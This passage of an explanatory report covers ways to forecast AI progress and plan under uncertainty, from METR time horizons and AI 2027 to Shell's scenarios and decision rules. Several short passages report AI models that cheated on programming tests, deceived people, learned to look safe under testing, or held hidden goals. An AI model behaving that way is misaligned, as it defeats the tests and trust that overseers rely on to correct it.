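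Naam used this data, and similar data from Google, to estimate how long a real task agents can complete 80% of the time. His estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Converting Capabilities Index scores into time horizons gives figures 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied.

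His comparison is a good reason not to staff a project based on METR's hours. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, because success on OpenAI's longer tasks at least doubled in seven months. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

METR has since tried to narrow the gap by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs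 useful. A forecaster who extends the coding trend to all of AI research assumes that this kind of judgement will improve at a similar rate.

### Asking experts and forecasters

Surveys can cover things that no test measures, such as whether companies will trust AI with a whole occupation. The organiser defines an event, asks each participant either how likely it is to happen by a given date or by what date it will reach a given probability, and combines the answers, often by taking the median. This works well if the participants have relevant knowledge and their errors are not all in the same direction.

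The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys scientists who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), drew 2,778 responses in late 2023. Metaculus is a public website where anyone can make a forecast and revise it at any time. Its forecast dates therefore reflect news within days, but its participants are self-selected.

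People who are expert at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was framed. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The respondents probably had no settled forecast for the survey to collect.

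### Modelling AI research

Surveys rarely show why a group holds its view. Forecasters who build a model of AI research have to express their reasons as numbers, which other people can change.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built the AI Futures Model, which uses METR's trend to estimate when AI could take over coding at a leading developer. Automating coding speeds up research, but only partly, because researchers still need compute for experiments and judgement about which ones to run. Faster research produces better AI, which automates more of the work. But as the easy discoveries run out, each further advance takes more effort. The forecast depends on which of these two effects is stronger.

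A much simpler calculation shows how the forecast date changes if doublings speed up or slow down. Seven doublings take a 12-hour horizon to 1,536 hours, about nine months of full-time work. If every doubling takes 131 days, this takes 917 days and ends in August 2028. If AI speeds up research so much that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 131 × (1 − 0.9⁷) / 0.1, or 683 days, ending in December 2027. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before because ideas get harder to find, the total is 1,243 days, ending in July 2029. These three paths look almost the same in the first months, so it is hard to tell them apart using past data. METR found in 2025 that a steady exponential fitted its measurements better than a curve that bends upwards, but those measurements came from before AI did much AI research.

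METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic provides some direct evidence of how much AI speeds up its own development. METR reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, something other than their own output limited the acceleration to about a factor of two. But they may have overestimated, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and METR reported no significant bottleneck.

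The estimate is disputed. Anthropic made METR redact some of the most important evidence, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Naam points out that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. OpenAI's 16.4 index points a year are only 17% more than Epoch's 14, which suggests a much smaller speed-up across the industry. However, METR's estimate includes unreleased Anthropic models, and an index based on public models would miss their effect.

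### Why the dates differ by decades

The table gives each group's median dates. The AI Futures dates come from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Halstead.

| Forecasters | When they answered | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and plays a difficult video game | August 2028 |
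| Lifland | April 2026 | AI can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "General" AI: one system passes a long Turing test and hard knowledge and programming tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
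| AI Impacts respondents | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | Same as for FRI superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Late 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differences in how they define the milestone. Replacing one company's programmers is much easier than beating a top professional in every office occupation, and a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay the second by years. A person could expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2045 without contradiction.

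FRI's dates also apply only if AGI arrives this century, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. Someone who held both of the panel's median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance would be later than 2050.

The remaining disagreement is over empirical assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to speed up its own development, and progress on coding tests to carry over to most of what a research company does. Someone who doubts either assumption will give a later date. Changing a few assumptions alters the forecast even within one family of models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of the AI Futures Model by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, with an estimate of about 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research.

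Averaging the eight dates would be a mistake, since the average would not refer to any particular event. A planner should choose the event that affects the decision and look for forecasts of it.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI's test results would improve. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's best score a year later on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the typical expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the typical superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI reached that standard in July 2025. FRI now says recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating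 progress.

People close to the data have also underestimated AI progress. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering in 2026 felt much too conservative just a month after she made them. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by 15% to 30% this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it found one at Anthropic.

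Forecast dates for broad milestones moved much earlier between 2020 and 2024, but some have since moved later. Benjamin Todd reported in *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) that Metaculus forecasters had put general AI about 50 years away in 2020 but, as of December 2024, gave it a 50% chance by 2031. By July 2026, nineteen months later, that date had moved to October 2032, still about six years away. Part of the delay may come from Metaculus's definition, which requires a system to assemble a model car as well as pass written tests. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 in April 2025 to about 2030 that November, and the following April his median for the automation of coding moved earlier, to mid-2028. Because a forecast like this can shift by two years within months, it is a poor basis for a ten-year commitment.

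Anthropic made one of the boldest forecasts by a developer. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, it said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company used the term for systems that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface available to a person working at a computer, and work through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or weeks.

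The forecast period is not over, and Anthropic has unreleased models that are more capable than its public ones. Still, the public evidence in early December 2026 does not show AI that meets that description. Models have made large gains in mathematics and coding, but OpenAI's agents fail at most research tasks longer than four hours, METR's staff found the AI-designed tests useless, and people still direct the research at Anthropic. Anthropic's forecast was probably too early on the full definition. But dismissing it in 2025 and planning for slow progress would have been a larger error, because Anthropic's research may already be moving twice as fast as before.

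Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve on tests, and some have overestimated how soon AI would be able to do everything. A planner can use this record by asking which kind of forecast a decision depends on. A security team worried about AI that writes attacks on software should take the fast estimates seriously, because success at hacking is easy to check. A company that expects AI to replace its research managers has more reason to allow extra time.

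### What to take from a forecast

A planner needs the forecast range for the date when the decision takes effect. With METR's fastest and slowest growth rates, the ratio between the high and low projections doubles with every 161 days of lead time. It is about 3 after nine months, 5 after a year and 23 after two years.

METR's work on harder tasks shows how this can help. It said in January 2026 that it was developing them, and published results from them in November. An organisation that started building a similar set in February, knowing it would take nine months, would need tasks suited to November's models. From a 12-hour horizon, the three growth rates give about 31, 50 and 99 hours by then. The organisation could plan for all three by building tasks that take people between 10 and 200 hours. Some would then be too hard for the best models at any of the three rates, with a margin for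 error in the 12-hour starting point. It would be too early to design a full set of tests for 2028, so the organisation would do better to build part of that set now and decide on the rest later.

A forecast should also state the assumptions it depends on. The organisation in this example might write: "By November 2026 we expect a 50% time horizon of 30 to 100 hours on automatically scored software tasks. We assume that spending on compute keeps growing and that no developer pauses training for more than a few weeks." A reader who later learns that the horizon has reached 60 hours will then know that this figure is for software tasks at a 50% success rate, and will not use it to decide how many lawyers to hire.

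The planner should state just as clearly what evidence would change the range. A single new model usually won't be enough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered a factor of 13, so one measurement cannot distinguish between projections that differ by a factor of three. Several models in a row with horizons above 100 hours would be a reason to drop the slowest growth rate. If horizons kept doubling for a year but success on real research tasks did not improve, that would be a reason to stop using horizons to plan staffing. If a large developer halted training or lost its funding, the planner should redo the forecast immediately.

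## Writing scenarios when one forecast is not enough

A forecast range doesn't help much with a decision that depends on whether governments will agree to limit AI development, because there is no trend to extend. For such decisions, planners can use scenario planning, which means checking a plan against several possible futures.

### How Shell prepared for an oil crisis

The method's best-known user is the oil company Shell. From 1965 it planned with a system of forecasts that looked six years ahead. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that such forecasts were dangerous because they were usually right, so managers still relied on them when conditions changed.

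His first attempt, for Shell's French company in 1970, combined two questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open its oil market to foreign firms. The four resulting futures led only to obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. But while studying the questions, his team found that some things that had looked uncertain were already settled.

Wack called the consequences of events that have already happened "predetermined", and used the river Ganges as an example. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper basin, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week after the rain. A planner should work out as many such consequences as possible before deciding what is uncertain.

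For oil, Wack's team did this by asking what each producing country would want. Forecasts of demand assumed that Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but pumping that much would earn its government more than it could usefully spend. Iran needed the money, but its reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. No country had both plentiful oil and a good reason to pump it as fast as buyers wanted. The team concluded that prices would rise sharply, and that the only uncertainties were when, by how much, and how governments and companies would react.

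Shell's managers expected growth to continue, so in 1972 its scenario team also wrote out what that would require. In the "three-miracles" scenario, companies would have to find enormous new reserves in every oil region, producers would have to empty their fields to suit their customers, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each region. If there had been only three regions, with independent odds, the chance of finding enough in all of them would have been 0.3³, or 2.7%.

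The team then discarded some futures that no longer fit events. One had required ten years of low growth, but by 1973 the world economy was booming. The team made the price shock its main expectation and added two "phantom" scenarios, one in which the shock came five years late and one in which it came 15 years late. It didn't believe in either, but used them to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too soon.

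The shock came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than the team had assumed in its 1972 scenarios. Wack says that Shell adapted quickly, partly because it had given its national companies more freedom. But he also reports that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres had acted on the 1972 scenarios. Wack was an insider describing his own method, and he does not compare Shell with a similar company that did not use scenarios. The careful study of the producing countries may have helped Shell more than considering several futures did.

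### Four futures for one decision

A hypothetical AI developer with 400 researchers illustrates the method on a small scale. In December 2026 it is deciding whether to hire 100 people to check research done by AI agents. They would cost $40 million a year ($400,000 each) and take a year to hire and train.

The main forces are the skill of the agents, the supply of compute, the behaviour of rivals and the demands of governments. Some of this is already determined. OpenAI's agents succeed at nearly half of its two- to four-hour research tasks, and data centres already on order will add compute over the next two years. The developer will therefore need some reviewers whatever happens.

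Two questions remain open: whether AI systems will largely automate AI research by 2029, and whether the leading governments will coordinate their rules for AI. The table gives the four combinations of answers, with invented staffing needs for each. Anthropic's 2023 essay instead used the question of how hard it is to make AI safe.

| Future | What happens by 2029 | How the plan to hire 100 reviewers does | Signs to look for in 2027 |
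|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised automation | Agents do most research, and governments require people to approve it | The developer needs 250, but has a trained core to build on | Two developers report 80% success on week-long research tasks; the US and China agree to inspect large training runs |
| Race | Agents do most research, and no common rules apply | The developer needs 250, but managers overrule reviewers to keep up with rivals | A developer halves the time between model generations without hiring more researchers; a major government leaves talks on AI safety |
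| Shared rules | People still do most research, under common rules | 40 check research and 60 can prepare for government audits | Success on day-long research tasks hardly rises for a year; three large governments accept the same safety tests |
| Ordinary competition | People still do most research, and rules differ by country | 20 are enough, so the other 80 waste $32 million a year | Developers hire more junior researchers; safety talks end without an agreed text |

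The plan does worst in the race scenario, even though reviewers are needed as much there as under supervised automation. To fix this, the developer would have to give reviewers written authority to stop work, and do so before the pressure started. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve the problem, and a forecast of how many the developer will need would not have revealed it.

Each future has one sign for each question, so a developer can combine the signs. If agents succeed at week-long tasks and a major government leaves safety talks, the developer should prepare for the race. But some signs depend on what companies choose to publish, so outsiders may learn late that research is speeding up.

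Wack would have considered this table only a first step, like his French exercise. The next step is to study the actors, because the two questions may not be independent. Evidence that AI was speeding up its own development could frighten governments into an agreement, or make each more determined to win.

A tabletop exercise is one way to explore such reactions. People play the governments and companies, and a facilitator decides what follows from their moves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Racing between players tended to destabilise the game. Players often made international agreements, but these were hard to sustain. Cybersecurity was often crucial. These findings are the facilitators' observations rather than measurements, and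 a game's rules affect what its players do. The sessions can show planners ways for agreements to fail that they hadn't thought of, but they are weaker evidence that real agreements will fail.

### AI 2027, a single detailed path

*AI 2027*, the most widely discussed AI scenario, describes one path in detail. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, after extrapolating trends, consulting experts and running war games. In the story, an invented company called OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the company slows down. The group included many specific predictions so that it could check them later.

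Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in 2021, covering the next five years. *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, describes it as largely correct. Its errors included predicting American limits on chip exports and AI's first win over people at the board game Diplomacy much too late, and predicting a wave of AI propaganda that never arrived.

Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the story, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The individual results varied widely:

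- On a coding test called SWE-bench Verified, the group expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- A leading company's valuation was due to reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI's did so in October.
- The top American developers were at most two months apart. In the story the leader was three to nine months ahead.

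Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was harder to grade because the AI Futures Project had published an incorrect graph. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the group's model had implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research also scored badly, mainly because the group revised the starting point. It explained in a reply to a reader that the original figure came before a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

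The group graded its own predictions, but there are reasons to take the result seriously. It admitted the mistake in the graph and published its grades in a spreadsheet. It also averaged the grades by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. This gave a less flattering result than the 75% mean it would have got by counting each prediction equally.

The grade can be used to adjust the story's dates. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication and the end was 33. At 65% of the pace, those points would come after 21 / 0.65 = 32 months and 33 / 0.65 = 51 months, or around the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This adjustment assumes that events will follow the same path at a different speed, so it can't show whether they will take a different one.

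Some of the story's milestones for the end of 2026 can already be compared with events. The group expected the leading company to reach $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, and Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading. In the story, AI also makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. METR estimated the same speed-up at Anthropic but did not attribute all of it to AI.

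The prediction for time horizons is probably too high. The group's model implied an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was at four hours early in the year. Reaching 120 hours would take almost five more doublings, or about 14 months even at the fastest of METR's three growth rates.

### Sets of futures for governments

Governments need to know whether a policy will work under conditions they don't expect, so their advisers usually describe several possible futures instead of one. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four. For each scenario, the table gives the length of software task that AI would complete half the time by mid-2030.

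| Future | What happens to the doubling of task length | Task length | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | The rate stays the same | 24 days | Moore's law |
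| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before | More than a month | The falling cost of reading DNA |

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities. The experts they interviewed mostly expected something between the second and third futures, but thought a much wider range was possible.

The lowest figure was already out of date when the paper was published in February 2026. The paper's evidence ended in October 2025, and in the month it was published, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, three times the stalled future's figure for 2030. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. A government that uses the scenarios should therefore update the starting point and keep the four patterns of growth.

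*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, covers more than technical progress. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the office consulted over 70 experts and chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative. In the 2026 update, the office separated job losses from AI adoption, which made six uncertainties, and rewrote all five scenarios.

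Two of these futures, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, show why capability alone is a poor basis for policy. AI progress slows in both. In Slow Burn, businesses give AI limited access and autonomy, and security measures contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, freely available models nearly match the best private ones, so many more people can use and misuse AI. A department that prepared only for highly capable AI would not be ready for that misuse.

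The office left British government policy out of all five scenarios so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. It generally assumed that more capable AI would be more widely adopted, but acknowledges that this could be wrong, for example if laws or habits hold businesses back. Anyone testing a policy on jobs should therefore add a scenario in which AI is very capable but adopted slowly.

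### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something close to that missing future. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. A new AI method has to be turned into a useful product, then people have to adopt it, and then organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control, and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

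Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will be an ordinary technology and advise treating it as one. They don't present this as one of several possible futures, but their policy argument is about uncertainty. They argue that people who expect superintelligence soon and people who expect an ordinary technology disagree too deeply to settle on probabilities, and that a compromise between the two groups' policies could be worse than either. They therefore recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. Examples include reporting AI accidents, protecting whistleblowers and using AI to find security holes before attackers do. They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because those companies would become single points of failure.

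Much of this would be useful whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, arrived at a similar emphasis using a different method. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five futures, from a new AI winter (a collapse in progress and funding) to an intelligence explosion, and uses them to identify where society most needs to become more resilient.

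However, resilience only works if there is time to recover. In Take-Off, the most extreme of the British futures, AI systems have hidden goals and significant control over critical infrastructure by 2030. Better accident reports would not help much by then, though earlier limits on who can build such systems might have helped. Narayanan and Kapoor consider futures like this too speculative to justify the harm that such limits would do, but someone who gives these futures even a 5% chance may reasonably disagree.

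The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's revenue for a six-month period grew more than 13-fold in a year, so at least some customers are adopting AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. But the leading companies still rely on people to direct their research.

### Whether scenarios distort judgement

The main objection to scenarios is that detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole story has a 33% chance (0.8⁵), but readers tend to judge the story by how well its steps fit together.

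Professional forecasters also make the mistake of judging a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports an experiment they ran in 1982 with 115 people attending a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and also break off relations with the United States that year. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first.

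The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises in experiments that he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked political experts to estimate the chances of different outcomes for Canada, which then seemed at risk of breaking up, and for the Japanese economy. He then had them imagine many ways events might unfold and estimate the chances again. According to a summary by Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%, although only one of the outcomes could happen. An expert who gives one outcome 40% in a set that adds up to 158% is in effect giving it 40 / 158, or about 25%.

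The scenario exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their estimates for things that did not happen. The effect was strongest among open-minded specialists in the subject. People committed to one big theory, who normally forecast worse, dismissed the stranger scenarios. Planners at AI developers are likely to be open-minded specialists, so they may be especially prone to this error.

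Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to test plans, not to estimate odds. Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Shell's method was never really about predicting the future, and neither the OECD paper nor the British report gives probabilities. This is a good answer for the developer deciding on reviewers. Without knowing how likely a race was, it could still find the flaw in its plan, which was that managers might overrule the reviewers.

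The reply is weaker in other cases. By 1973 Wack's team was predicting the price shock, even if it couldn't say when the shock would come. The AI Futures Project openly uses its story to forecast, and it put a year in the title, which readers are likely to remember. The subtitle of *Introducing AI 2027* is "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and 2028 was Kokotajlo's median at the time. Even if a government writes down no odds, the amount it decides to spend on each danger will imply some.

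Planners can limit the damage by making the futures mutually exclusive and checking that their probabilities add up to 100%. Trainers in a later forecasting tournament taught people to imagine more futures and warned them about totals above 100%. The check works for the developer's four futures if the developer defines automation and coordination precisely, but not for the five British ones, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of all of them.

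Another remedy is to give the two jobs to different people. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint RAND and Metaculus project by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, proposes combining scenario planning with forecasts from a large group. For example, the developer's managers could write the four futures, then ask outside forecasters how likely each of the eight signs is by the end of 2027. The forecasters would see only the signs, such as a government leaving safety talks, and not the stories that make them seem likely.

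Detail can also make people more sceptical. Shell's managers found it easy to believe in steady growth until Wack's team listed the three miracles it required. An AI developer could test the future its managers prefer in the same way, by listing everything that must go right and multiplying the probabilities.

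## Choosing a strategy that does acceptably in several futures

Once planners have a set of futures, they still have to choose a strategy without knowing which future will happen. In 2023, for example, Anthropic had to decide what safety research to fund without knowing how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic divided the possible levels of difficulty into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely good enough. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give highly rated answers. The main dangers would then be misuse and social disruption, and Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers.

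In the intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would try to find safe ways to train powerful models and get others to use those methods. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so the company would raise the alarm. If control was nearly impossible but still achievable, Anthropic thought it might be best to halt AI progress while researchers worked on the problem.

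Anthropic gave no odds for the three kinds of scenario. It chose what it called a portfolio approach, aimed mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where it expected research to make the most difference. Some of the research would make AI systems safer, and some would measure how safe they are. The measurements would be useful in every scenario, because they could show that a system is safe if safety is easy, or help convince other people that safety is impossible if it is.

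Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that behaves well in very hard tests may be safe, or it may have learned to appear safe when tested. The company said it should therefore assume that it could be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence to rule that out. It also made a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a model performs internally, because it thought other methods had almost no chance of telling the two cases apart.

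### What Anthropic's staff have said since

Anthropic's researchers have since given different views on how hard it is to align an AI system, which means making it reliably act as its developers intend. In late 2025, an Anthropic researcher wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for colleagues, then adapted it for the public. The researcher described most current language models as "pretty well aligned", but argued that developers had so far met only the easy versions of the problem, where people could still check what models were doing and misbehaviour usually showed in the models' written reasoning.

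The researcher also updated some probabilities from early 2024. The estimated chance that training a model to predict text would alone produce a catastrophically misaligned system fell from 5–10% to 1–5%, because larger models trained this way had continued to act as predictors rather than pursue goals of their own. The researcher had been most worried about training models by trial and error on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, and had put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20–25%. Money and influence help with almost any such task, so this training could reward a model for seeking power and hiding it. Developers had done little training of this kind by late 2025, so it was still the biggest worry, and the good news was mostly about the danger that had seemed least likely in early 2024.

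Jan Leike, another Anthropic researcher, was more hopeful in January 2026. His essay *Alignment is not solved* is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He also noted, however, that several early models trained heavily by trial and error had cheated on programming tests or deceived people. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he added that people still have to do the work of solving it. Both researchers gave their own views, not a company position, and neither ruled out the need for much more research.

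The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that there was a decent chance governments would need to take much stronger action on AI, but he wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed then. He was writing about regulation, which can backfire, not about Anthropic's own precautions. Still, if the worst scenario looks like the best one until late, that evidence might not arrive in time to be useful.

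### Three ways to choose

A developer in this position might be choosing among three strategies. Strategy A improves existing safety techniques, strategy C measures danger and raises the alarm, and strategy B mixes the two. The table illustrates the choice with invented payoffs for each strategy if safety turns out to be easy, intermediate or hard. Higher numbers are better.

| Strategy | Easy | Intermediate | Hard | Average | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
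|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: improve existing techniques | 100 | 40 | 0 | 46.7 | 0 | 50 |
| B: mixed | 80 | 60 | 30 | 56.7 | 30 | 20 |
| C: measure danger and raise the alarm | 50 | 45 | 50 | 48.3 | 45 | 50 |

A planner who maximises *expected value* multiplies each payoff by the probability of that future and adds the results. If the three futures are equally likely, B has the highest expected value, at (80 + 60 + 30) / 3 = 56.7.

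A planner who uses *maximin* chooses the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. That is C, which never scores below 45.

A planner who uses *minimax regret* chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. A strategy's regret in a given future is the gap between its payoff and the best available payoff in that future. The best payoffs in the three futures are 100, 60 and 50, so B's regrets are 20, 0 and 20. A has a regret of 50 in the hard future and C has a regret of 50 in the easy one, so the planner chooses B.

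The planner doesn't need exact probabilities to choose B. Let p be the probability of the easy future, and suppose the other two are equally likely. The expected values are then:

- A: 100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p
- B: 80p + 45(1 − p) = 45 + 35p
- C: 50p + 47.5(1 − p) = 47.5 + 2.5p

B beats C when p is above 7.7% and beats A when p is below 55.6%. A manager who thinks there is a 15% chance that safety is easy and a colleague who thinks the chance is 50% can therefore both support B without first settling their disagreement.

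### What each rule assumes

Expected value depends on the payoffs as much as on the probabilities. If B scored less than 5 in the hard future instead of 30, C would have the higher expected value at equal odds. Someone who believes a mixed strategy would still lead to catastrophe in that future would give B a large negative score. Two people can agree on how likely the hard future is and still disagree about the strategy, because only one of them thinks a company that keeps building powerful models will be able to stop in time.

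Maximin needs no probabilities, so it is attractive when nobody trusts the probability estimates and the worst outcome would be irreversible. But it ignores how likely each future is. Even if the developer were 99% sure that safety was easy, under maximin it would still choose C, with an expected value of about 50, over A, with an expected value of 99. The choice also depends on which futures the planner includes. If the planner adds a disaster in which every strategy scores zero, all three have the same worst payoff and maximin can't distinguish between them.

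The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, as a compromise, taking a weighted average of each strategy's best and worst payoffs. In this example, B has the highest average if the best payoff gets between a third and 60% of the weight. The planner has to justify the weight, which is hardly easier than justifying a probability.

Minimax regret is less extreme than maximin, but adding a strategy that the developer rejects can change which of the others it should choose. Suppose the developer adds strategy D, which is to stop building frontier models and campaign for an international halt, with payoffs of 10, 20 and 90. The best payoff in the hard future is now 90, so B's regret there rises from 20 to 60. C's largest regret stays at 50 and D's is 90, so the developer should now choose C, even though D is the worst choice in both of the other futures. A company that never considers stopping could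 therefore choose a different strategy from one that considers and rejects it.

All three rules, as used here, also treat the difficulty of safety as independent of the developer's choice. That is reasonable for the technical problem but not for the danger as a whole. Transformer quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. If he is right that the risk depends strongly on how hard people try, raising the alarm could make a bad outcome less likely, and the planner should use different probabilities for each strategy.

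### Robust decision making

A small table is enough to compare three strategies across three futures. *Robust decision making*, the method that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses a computer to compare strategies across hundreds or thousands of futures.

The method grew out of arguments at RAND about military simulations. When Britain sent a fleet to the Falkland Islands in 1982, analysts who distrusted the simulations challenged their colleagues to predict how the war would go. The colleagues declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. Lempert and others later concluded that the analysts should instead have asked whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to bring. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the aim as making better decisions rather than better predictions.

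In an early study that used this method, Lempert and David Robalino asked whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise cleaner technology.

1. **Frame the decision.** The people involved agree on their goals, the available strategies, the uncertainties and a model that connects them. Here the goals were high economic output and low emissions. The strategies were a tax, a subsidy, both or neither. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as the future cost of each energy technology and how quickly news about it would spread.
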